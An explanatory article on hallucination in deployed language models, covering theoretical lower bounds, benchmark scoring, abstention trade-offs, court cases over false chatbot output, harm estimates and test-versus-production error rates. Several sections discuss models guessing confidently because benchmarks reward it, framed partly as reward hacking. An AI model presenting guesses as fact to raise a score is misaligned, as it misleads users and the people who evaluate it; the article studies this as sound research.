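# Hallucination risk in deployed AI systems, on tested and untested prompts

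## What is a hallucination, and why do language models produce them?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in response to text. Companies build products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on these models, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents and write software. Models sometimes present as fact a plausible statement that is false, or that the source they were given does not support. Researchers call this a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots in November 2025, "What does PGGB stand for?" All three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

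Researchers often call a hallucination intrinsic when it contradicts a source that the user supplied. For example, a model might summarize the report of a clinical trial with 120 patients and give the number as 210. An extrinsic hallucination is a false claim about the world that can't be checked against anything in the prompt, such as a wrong date of birth for a real person. A reader can catch the wrong patient number by comparing the summary with the report, but needs an outside record to catch the wrong date of birth.

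An abstention is a refusal to answer or a response such as "I don't know her date of birth". It may disappoint the user, but it contains no false claim about the person.

Ordinary reasoning errors are harder to separate from hallucinations. If a model copies the figures 120 and 80 correctly from a report but adds them up to 190, it has not invented any source material. The error taxonomy in *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* separates such mistakes, made "despite accurate source information", from fabricated content. However, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the 2026 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, got "2" or "3" in ten trials, and classified the result as an intrinsic hallucination. Many people would call that a counting error. The theory below treats all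 errors alike, so it does not depend on this distinction.

### How a model produces its answers

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters until the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the model further, often with human ratings of its responses, so that it follows instructions and repeats fewer common falsehoods. After release, a user or a connected system sends the model a prompt. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

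The software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can get different responses. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. The responses were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### From a yes/no test to an error rate

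False training text is one cause of false answers, but Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their proof links generating text to the simpler task of judging whether a text is valid.

Take all plausible texts and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Let g be the generative error rate, the probability that a text from the model falls in E. Now set up a test called "is it valid?". Half of its items are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test, since it assigns a probability to every text: count a text as "valid" if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as "error" otherwise. Let m be the share of items that this rule gets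 wrong. Then

g ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and one correct one. The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the probability threshold and the share of training text that does.

The factor of two comes from the two ways the rule can fail the test. If the rule accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, while the test gives it a weight of only 1/(2|E|), so the error adds at least twice as much to g as to m. If the rule rejects valid texts, some share of the training text lies below the threshold, and about the same share of a calibrated model's output must too. Valid texts can make up very little of that share of the output, because they are few and each has a tiny probability, so nearly all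 of it must be errors.

The result holds for any architecture that fits a probability distribution to text. Its proof does not involve mistakes accumulating from one word to the next, which is how the Live Science article *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* explains the doubling.

The strength of the inequality therefore depends on δ, which measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they give a 30% chance. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions, further training will make that change. Post-training need not keep δ small. OpenAI's published plots for GPT-4, which the 2025 preprint reprints, show that the pretrained model is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and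 that the version after reinforcement learning is less so. The inequality therefore describes pretrained models, and in principle it need not constrain a finished chatbot.

### Facts that appear once

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell valid spellings from errors, and its misclassification rate, m, is low. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the hallucination rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If that share is 20% for birthdays, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

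The link relies on a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that do not appear at all, and the share of once-seen items is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. The training data contain no information about a new fact, so the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats the answers to such facts as if they were picked at random after training ended. The yes/no test is then a coin toss on these facts, so m is one half for them, and 2m includes the whole share of unseen facts.

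The predicted errors therefore need not fall on the facts seen once in training. The supplement describes a calibrated model that memorises every fact in its training data, even those that appear only once, and errs only on facts that never appear. The facts seen once are used to estimate how much the training data is missing.

The 20% figure is also a rounded one. With s for the share of once-seen facts and N for the number of training examples, the full theorem reads

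g ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with at least 99% probability, where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For s = 20%, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum works out at about 18% with 100 million training examples and under 8% with one million. The gap closes as the data grow. An upper bound in the same theorem shows that some calibrated model gets down to roughly s, so within its setting the estimate is tight.

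That setting is stylised. Each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The training text contains no errors, though it may contain abstentions. The model is pretrained and calibrated. Its questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails. It matters for deployment because the theorem takes the mix of questions users send as given.

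*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the bound that did not include prompts or abstentions. It also assumed that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. According to *Innovation* (2026), this assumption can be relaxed to let the likelihoods differ by up to a fixed factor, but the result is weaker.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this relationship in trained models in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They built training sets of film facts, controlling how often each fact recurred, and trained simple models that predict each item from the one before it. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half the slope expected under perfect calibration, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it. They then deliberately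 made the models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40%, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. The experiments used small models and fine-tuning runs on artificial data, so they support the direction of the effect but don't establish a hallucination rate for commercial systems.

The bound leaves much unexplained. Country capitals recur constantly in training text, so s is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong, as the theory would suggest. References to books and articles also recur, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. The miscounted Ds have a similar cause, since the model receives DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as separate letters.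 DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before it answers, counts correctly. The 2025 preprint also lists false training text, problems too hard to compute and prompts unlike anything in training as causes.

### Why scoring rewards a guess

Post-training should remove many of these errors, since a model can learn to output "I don't know". On this account, it has not done so partly because of how benchmarks (the standard tests developers use to compare models) are scored. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, while an abstention scores zero, so even a wild guess raises the expected score. A model that guesses a random date for an unknown birthday, for example, scores 1/365 of a point on average.

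OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Response | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's, but it gave almost three times as many false answers. The table does not show that gpt-5-thinking-mini is reliable, though. It answered 48% of the questions and got more than half of those wrong. Both models date from 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro already answered about 71% correctly in runs for the *Nature* paper in February 2026.

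Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" may score 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors scores 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models, so a technique that trades a few correct answers for many fewer false ones appears to make a model worse.

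The remedy they propose is an old one from school examinations, a penalty for wrong answers, with the addition that the prompt states the penalty. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds

t = L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly prints a penalty of 2 beside the 75% threshold.) A business can use the same rule to decide when its system should answer, with L as the harm of a false answer relative to the benefit of a correct one. The rule requires a decent estimate of p for each prompt.

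Current models make that estimate poorly. The *Nature* paper describes a test in which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were told the penalties for wrong answers. All four abstained more as the penalties rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they still answered so many questions wrongly that their total scores were negative, and each would have scored higher by never answering. Generating two responses and abstaining if they disagreed helped, but under ordinary accuracy scoring the same check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's result from 0.71 to 0.61.

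None of this establishes how much of today's hallucination comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and rewarded guessing as causes but don't separate the two empirically. Their experiments show that models respond to a stated scoring rule. The claim that leaderboards led models to guess in the first place is plausible but remains an inference.

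### Is hallucination inevitable?

OpenAI says hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain. The preprint's deliberately trivial example is a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, and it doesn't contradict the bound because it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. The 2023 paper, despite its title, also warns against concluding that hallucination is unavoidable.

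*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) offers the most direct rebuttal. It argues that the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, tracks which words occur together and cannot detect when it lacks a fact. On this view, better incentives would change the style of the model's output but not the cause of its hallucinations. An abstention would be another learned phrase, unconnected to whether the model lacks the fact. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that the solution is an external checker that compares each claim with a structured store of facts and blocks any that fail.

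The SimpleQA data are evidence against the strong form of this claim. In the *Nature* paper's rerun, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of questions right and 76.7% wrong when prompted to always guess. Without that instruction, it abstained on 63.2%, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. If it had abstained at random, it would have got only about 8% of all questions right. It abstained mostly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, so something in the model tracks, imperfectly, which questions it is likely to get wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim about external checks is better supported, although a checker can confirm only the facts it has stored, much like the preprint's question-answering program.

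Abstention reduces false answers but also loses correct ones. In the same rerun, GPT-5-mini lost about a quarter of its correct answers while avoiding nearly three quarters of its false ones. Calibration alone does not keep this loss small. A model that is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot help identify the bad answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and finds that reducing errors to 5% requires discarding 52% of the valid answers. A system that abstains on every input never hallucinates, as *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes, so the useful question is how many inputs can still get a correct answer.

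The Live Science article, republished from The Conversation, predicts that users would quickly leave a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their queries. It adds that estimating confidence for every response takes considerably more computing. Its evidence about users is an analogy with an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where engagement dropped when the display flagged uncertain readings. The article expects the extra computing to be worth its cost in medical diagnosis, financial trading and supply chains, because a false answer there costs more than the computing needed to withhold it.

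## Why do hallucinations matter once a model is in use?

When ordinary software fails, it often crashes or displays an error message. A language model gives a false answer in the same form and confident tone as a correct one, and the system logs both as normal responses. Users may act on the false answer before anyone checks it, and the company running the system may learn of the mistake only when someone complains.

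Automatic filters catch only some of these mistakes. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 68 published conversations in which a chatbot's output could harm the company that deployed it, and ran them through ten moderation systems. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 8 of the 68, and Microsoft's Azure tools flagged 33. The conversations include insults, privacy breaches and other failures as well as hallucinations, but Le Jeune and colleagues say such filters miss fabrications because they have no reliable source to compare a claim with. GPT-4o flagged 61 of the 68 when given a description of each type of failure.

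### Estimating the harm

A simple formula gives the expected harm:

expected harm = volume × error rate × share not caught × cost per error

Suppose a system gives 1 million answers a day and 1% of them, or 10,000, are false. If users act on 20% of those without noticing the mistake, 2,000 false answers have consequences. At an average cost of $5 each, the harm comes to $10,000 a day. Halving any one of the four factors halves the total. A company can therefore reduce harm without changing the model by catching more errors, although checking also costs money.

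Multiplying averages can give the wrong total when the most expensive errors are also the hardest to notice. Suppose that 9,900 of the 10,000 false answers would cost $1 each and the other 100 would cost $1,000 each. The average cost is $10.99, so 2,000 uncaught errors would come to about $22,000. But if users notice none of the expensive errors, the 2,000 include all 100 of them, and the true total is $101,900. It is safer to calculate the harm separately for each kind of error and then add the results.

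The formula also leaves open who pays, which may be the user, the company or someone who has never used the system.

### Who has paid for false answers?

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a customer who acted on a chatbot's wrong advice. On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, applied for the refund within a week and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words"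 and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found that customers had no reason to double-check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages. Moffatt had by then been without the money for about 15 months. The case shows that a company can be held liable for a chatbot's false statement, but it is not evidence that a language model hallucinated, because Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used.

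Courts have the largest public record of hallucinations that got past the people using the model. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings, most of them citations of cases that do not exist. It had 1,455 cases by May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to a vendor's blog post that quotes the database (Vaquill, 2026).

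The count rose by half in five months, but we can't calculate an error rate from it. A filing enters the database only if someone notices the problem and a court writes about it, so the rise could reflect more use of AI, more checking or both. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* (2026) reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors in American cases. Invented cases made up 53% of the errors, misdescriptions of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. The true share of misdescriptions may be higher, because finding one requires reading the opinion, whereas a search of a legal database will expose an invented case. People without a lawyer were responsible for 60% of the cases. Recorded fines and other monetary sanctions totalled more than $1.15 million.

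A client can lose a case because their lawyer filed false citations. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in New York in which a defence lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. The court ordered him to explain, and his response contained another false citation, as did a later brief. In February 2026 Judge Failla entered a default judgment against his client, one of the most severe sanctions a civil court can impose. The client therefore lost without a decision on the merits. In October the judge also ordered the lawyer personally to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

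The judge was punishing the lawyer's repeated refusal to verify his work, and a single hallucination would probably have drawn a much smaller penalty. Other misconduct can also lead to a larger one. The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* (2026) describes a second New York case, in which a judge ordered a plaintiff's side to pay fees over motions that cited invented cases. Those motions also violated an earlier order against filing them, so the hallucinations were only part of the reason for the penalty.

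Some outcomes are milder. One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course but still granted part of his motion, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits. But the opposing party and the court still lose time and money, as New York judge Linda Kevins warned in a January ruling.

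In a German case, hallucinations harmed companies that were not using the system. Google's search page can display an AI Overview, a summary that a language model composes from web pages. In January 2026, searches for the publisher Verlagshaus24 with the German word for "scam" produced overviews that began with "Yes". They associated the publisher with subscription traps and unconnected companies, and one overview also named its subsidiary GeraMond. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies. The page displayed as the first source did not mention the publishers.

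The publishers sent Google a formal complaint on 2 February. They told the court that a search eight days later still produced a similar overview. On 28 May the court issued a preliminary injunction that bars Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google must pay 80% of the court costs and the two publishers 10% each. The injunction does not compensate the publishers for any business they lost.

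Google argued that users could check the overview against its links and knew that they should. The court answered that the overview reads as a complete answer with no hint that it might be unreliable, so users normally have no reason to check. It added that a summary everyone had to verify would be much less useful. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google has since repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify".

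The court also reasoned that the victims would have no legal remedy if Google were not liable, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the false claims. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) lists this as one of three grounds for the judgment. The law is not settled, however. The Regional Court of Berlin II ruled on AI search only days later, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), and the law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) notes that the two decisions take different approaches.

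### Why the error rate alone misleads

A system with a lower error rate can still cause more harm, because a wrong publication date and a wrong drug dose count equally toward the rate. Suppose one system is wrong in 2% of its answers and each error that users miss costs $1, while another is wrong in 0.5% and each missed error costs $100. If users miss a fifth of the errors in both, the first system causes $4 of harm per 1,000 answers and the second causes $100.

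Real costs can vary by much more than this. In most of the incidents that Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed, the deployer did not even change its system. But they also cite a promotional video in which Google's Bard chatbot gave inaccurate information, contributing to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company.

Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes a way to include severity when evaluating medical advice. The method searches each response for phrases that could lead to harm if a patient acted on them, such as instructions to stop taking a drug, dosages or advice about whether to seek emergency care. Each phrase has a weight, set by hand, so that discouraging someone from seeking care counts for more than a general expression of urgency. The score is

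(total weight of the risky phrases found) / (1 + log(1 + length in tokens))

The denominator keeps a response from scoring highly just because it is long.

Doshi used the score to evaluate three sizes of FLAN-T5, an older family of small models, on 200 artificial patient questions. One asked what to do after missing a dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The table shows the share of responses containing each kind of language.

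| Kind of language | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about treatment | 13.5% | 2.5% | 31% |
| Urgency, or whether to seek care | 0.5% | 2% | 33.5% |
| Warnings against a drug or action | 27.5% | 7% | 3% |

The models differ in both how often they give advice that a patient could act on and what kind of advice they give. Phi-3-mini, a newer small model, had an average score of 0.36, but a tenth of its responses scored about 0.98 or more, so the average alone doesn't show how bad the worst responses are. Prompts that invited advice about managing a condition raised the scores substantially, so users' questions affect the severity of errors as well as their number.

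The score does not measure whether the advice is correct. Telling someone with chest tightness to go to an emergency room raises the score, although it may be the best advice. The experiment therefore shows how much could go wrong if a response were false. Showing that two models with equal hallucination rates cause different amounts of harm would also require clinicians to judge the responses. Even so, a hospital comparing two systems would need something like Doshi's weights alongside an error rate.

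### How errors build up over a long task

Many systems now carry out tasks in several steps, and each step may rely on the ones before it. If each step has a probability p of introducing an error, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step has a 1% error rate, a 20-step task has about an 18% chance of containing an error, and a 100-step task has about a 63% chance. Keeping the risk for the 20-step task down to 1% would require an error rate of about 0.05% per step. These figures assume that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. But in programming, for example, code that fails to run can reveal an error in time to fix it, so the final result may be better than calculated.

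Errors may also cluster. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026) examined long factual responses from the Qwen3 family of open models, using a checker built on Claude that searched the web for evidence on each claim. Unsupported claims were 1.08 times as frequent after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 times as frequent in the model with 8 billion.

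The 8-billion-parameter model followed a supported claim with an unsupported one about 29% of the time. Multiplying that rate by 1.71 gives about 50% after an unsupported claim. If those two rates held throughout a long response, about 37% of its claims would be unsupported, compared with 29% if an unsupported claim had no effect on what followed.

This kind of dependence does not change the 18% in the example above, provided that the 1% is the error rate after a correct step, because the chance of completing all 20 steps without an error depends only on that rate. The dependence does change how many more errors follow the first, and so how much work it takes to repair the result.

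The pattern alone does not prove that one fabrication causes the next. When a response turns to an obscure subject, several claims in a row may be false because the model knows little about it. Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only responses with both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. This controls for some differences in difficulty between topics, but a single response can still have easy and hard parts.

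An intervention gives stronger evidence. Chakrabarti used a larger model as a reference and, after a fabrication, made the smaller model less likely to pick words on which the two models' disagreement was far from its average, while keeping that average the same. Applying this adjustment only between a fabrication and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second fabrications. The text a model generates just after a false claim therefore seems to affect whether it makes another. However, the larger model provides information that a deployed system would not normally have, and Chakrabarti describes the result as a ceiling on what a practical method could achieve.

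Larger models made fewer errors overall, although the study's title suggests that they are less reliable. On one set of general-knowledge prompts, 11% of the 32-billion-parameter model's claims were unsupported at the start of its responses. That rate rose by 153%, to roughly 28%, by the end. The smallest model's rate rose from 63% to about 72%. The larger model did better throughout, but its early error rate was a much worse predictor of its later one. A company that tested only short answers could badly underestimate the error rate in long reports.

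Later fabrications may also be harder to detect. When a fabrication began, the models' uncertainty about the next token rose sharply, but it fell by half within one token. A monitoring tool that relies on that uncertainty could flag the first false claim and miss later ones.

All the experiments used long English responses from open models with reasoning mode off. They did not cover software agents, programming or summaries of supplied documents, and no human checked a sample of the automatic labels. The figure of 1.71 should not be used in a calculation about a 20-step agent, but it is a good reason to doubt the assumption of independence.

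### How large a share of AI failures is hallucination?

Published estimates of the share of AI failures that involve hallucination differ widely. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute more than a third of the incidents they reviewed to misinformation and fabrication, the largest of their ten categories. Ellison (2026) cites a report by the vendor ChatSee, *The State of Enterprise AI Failures: 2026*, that puts hallucination-related problems at less than 10% of failures. Ellison concludes that concern about hallucination is increasingly misplaced, because companies are moving from chatbots to agents that carry out tasks and can fail in other ways.

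| | RealHarm | ChatSee report |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Giskard, an AI-testing company | ChatSee, an AI vendor |
| What it counts | Publicly documented conversations that could harm the deployer | Failures observed in companies' AI systems, 2023–2026 |
| Number of failures | 68 | More than 10,000 |
| Share involving hallucination | More than a third | Less than 10% |

RealHarm's sample is small because Le Jeune and colleagues started with over 700 incidents and kept only those with a credible record of the conversation. They warn against treating the dataset as a quantitative benchmark. Journalists and social media users are more likely to publicise a bizarre false answer than a routine failure inside a company, so the selection probably favours hallucination. RealHarm's category is also broader than hallucination and includes a 2016 exchange in which Microsoft's Tay chatbot denied the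 Holocaust, which the dataset also labels as discrimination.

ChatSee's sample is much larger, but a large sample can still be biased. A failed order leaves an obvious trace, while a false answer may leave none if the customer believes it. Analysts may also classify the same failure differently. If an agent invents an order number and the order then fails, one analyst might record a hallucination and another a failed workflow. Both companies also have a commercial interest in which risks their customers worry about.

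The two figures can both be right, since they describe different collections of failures. The share can also fall even if the number of hallucinations stays the same. If a company records 100 hallucinations among 300 failures one year and 100 among 1,200 the next, the share falls from 33% to about 8%. Ten per cent of ChatSee's 10,000 failures would be 1,000 events, many times more than RealHarm's entire collection.

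A survey by Sinch, which sells to businesses, suggests that hallucination still affects companies' decisions. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* covered 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. Exposure of customer data was the most common reason for withdrawing an agent, followed by "hallucination or brand risk", a category that doesn't separate false answers from other embarrassments. Companies with the most mature oversight withdrew agents at a higher rate, 81%, which Sinch's chief product officer attributes to better monitoring. If that is correct, a company that reports few failures may be failing to detect them.

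None of these sources records how many answers caused no trouble. They can help a company decide which failures to look for, but the error rate in the harm formula has to come from a sample of all the system's answers.

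## What is the difference between observed risk and latent risk?

Observed risk is the failure rate measured on a finite set of test prompts. Latent risk is the probability that the system will fail on the prompts it receives in use, whether or not any test has shown a failure. The error rate in a test can be very different from the rate users will experience, but a company has only test results until it releases the system and can sample its real answers.

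To define both exactly, let p(x) be the per-prompt failure probability, which is the chance that one fresh response to the prompt x is a failure, with the model and its settings fixed. If a model gets someone's birthday wrong in 30% of runs, p(x) for that question is 0.3. Let P(x) be the share of production prompts that are x. Then

latent risk = Σ P(x) p(x)

where the sum runs over every prompt that users might send. If a test produces n responses and a grader labels k of them as failures,

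observed risk = k/n

Here, a failure means a hallucination, so abstentions do not count.

Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives similar definitions, but assumes that a given input always produces a hallucination or always produces a faithful answer. That makes p(x) either 0 or 1, which does not fit a chatbot that can answer the same question differently each time. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, allow values between 0 and 1. Their experiments measured unsafe responses, not factual errors, but the definition applies to both.

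Two systems with the same amount of latent risk can differ in how it is spread across prompts. For example, systems A and B could both have a latent risk of 1%. System A always gives a false answer to the 1% of prompts that concern one discontinued product, and makes no other errors. System B has a 1% chance of error on every prompt. Both give false answers at the same average rate, but the company can repair A by correcting or blocking one topic, while B needs a better model or a check on every answer. The company cannot tell from the 1% average which of these systems it has.

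### How the mix of prompts changes the error rate

Suppose a customer-service model errs on 1% of common questions, 5% of questions about company policy and 30% of obscure questions. The developers test it mostly on common questions, but customers ask many more obscure questions than the tests include.

| Kind of question | Error rate | Share of test | Share of production | Errors per 1,000 test prompts | Errors per 1,000 production prompts |
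|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1% | 80% | 50% | 8 | 5 |
| Policy | 5% | 15% | 20% | 7.5 | 10 |
| Obscure | 30% | 5% | 30% | 15 | 90 |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | 30.5 | 105 |

The error rate is 3.05% in the test and 10.5% in production, even though the model and its error rate on each kind of question are the same in both. Obscure questions account for about half of the errors in the test and 86% of those in production.

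The size of the effect depends on how much the error rate varies between kinds of prompt. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Accuracy would be about 87% if 90% of users' questions resembled the easier set and the rest the harder one, and about 59% if those proportions were reversed.

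The effect is often smaller. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports the accuracy of 15 open models on four different mixes of English questions, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy ranged only from 64.2% to 68.3%. But the mix could still change which model scored higher. Qwen3-Next-80B beat Qwen3-30B by 73.4% to 72.6% on a random mix, but lost by 72.7% to 74.4% on a mix based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

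A test can also overstate the risk, because developers often pick difficult prompts to find faults. Zhao compares this to a driving lesson, where the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner finds hard. A driving examination is meant to resemble ordinary driving, so its result is a better guide to how the learner will drive afterwards.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a reason to expect benchmarks to be too optimistic. A bridge with equal numbers of strong 2-metre spans and weak 8-metre spans has an average span of 5 metres. But 80% of the walk across it is on the long spans, so the average span under a walker's feet is 6.8 metres. In Gans's model, the spans are gaps between the things an AI system knows, and a benchmark that counts every gap once gives too little weight to the large ones. If the known points are scattered at random, the average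 uncertainty is twice as high for users as on the benchmark. This result assumes that questions are spread evenly over all topics. If people ask mostly about well-known subjects, the benchmark could be too pessimistic instead.

### Reweighting the test results

A company that knows its production mix can correct for the difference. It measures the error rate on each kind of prompt in the test, then averages those rates using the production shares as weights:

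estimated latent risk = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

Here e₁ is the test error rate for the first kind of prompt and w₁ is that kind's share of production prompts. Statisticians call this direct standardisation. Huang (2026) applies it to AI agents under the same name in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* Gans suggests taking the weights from usage logs.

For example, a test of 2,000 prompts might produce 16 errors on 1,600 common questions, 15 on 300 policy questions and 30 on 100 obscure ones. The raw error rate is 61/2,000, or 3.05%. Reweighting gives

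0.5 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% = 10.5%

The corrected figure is less precise than the raw rate because it relies heavily on only 100 obscure questions. Its 95% margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the raw rate, although the raw rate's narrower margin is around the wrong number. If the developers had instead used 1,200 obscure questions and 400 of each other kind, the margin after reweighting would be about 1 point. So it can make sense to test the riskiest prompts more often than they occur in use, provided the analysis corrects for the oversampling.

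According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), reweighting gives the right answer only if each kind of prompt has the same error rate in the test as in production, and the test covers every kind that occurs in production.

The error rate for one kind of question may differ if customers word their questions differently from the testers. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues that varied the format of prompts without changing their meaning. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. The error rate on neatly formatted test questions about refunds may therefore be a poor guide to the error rate on the questions customers type on their phones.

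Kinds of prompt missing from the test are a harder problem, because reweighting cannot estimate their risk. Suppose that 10% of production prompts ask about a document the user has uploaded, that the test contained none of these, and that the other 90% follow the mix above. The other 90% contribute 9.45 percentage points to the latent risk, and the document questions could add anything from 0 to 10 points, so the total is between 9.45% and 19.45%. Huang's procedure labels such a comparison "unsupported" unless the evaluator limits the claim to the kinds of task that the test covered.

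*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each failure by the ratio of the prompt's probability in production to its probability in the test. In the customer-service example, obscure questions make up 30% of production prompts and 5% of test prompts, so each failure on one counts six times. This calculation also fails for any kind of prompt that the test omits, because it would require dividing by zero. Testers can prevent this by drawing some of their prompts from the production mix. If a sixth of the test prompts come from that mix, no ratio can exceed 6.

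Another solution is to build a test that matches production from the start. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a benchmark for a company's internal AI platform, where 12% of requests let the model use software tools. The developers matched the benchmark to these requests by subject, number of tools, stage of the dialogue and number of steps. But a test with a representative mix of prompts can still miss false statements. This benchmark's scoring checks only whether free text is present, not whether it is correct, so a model could invent a reason for a refund and still pass.

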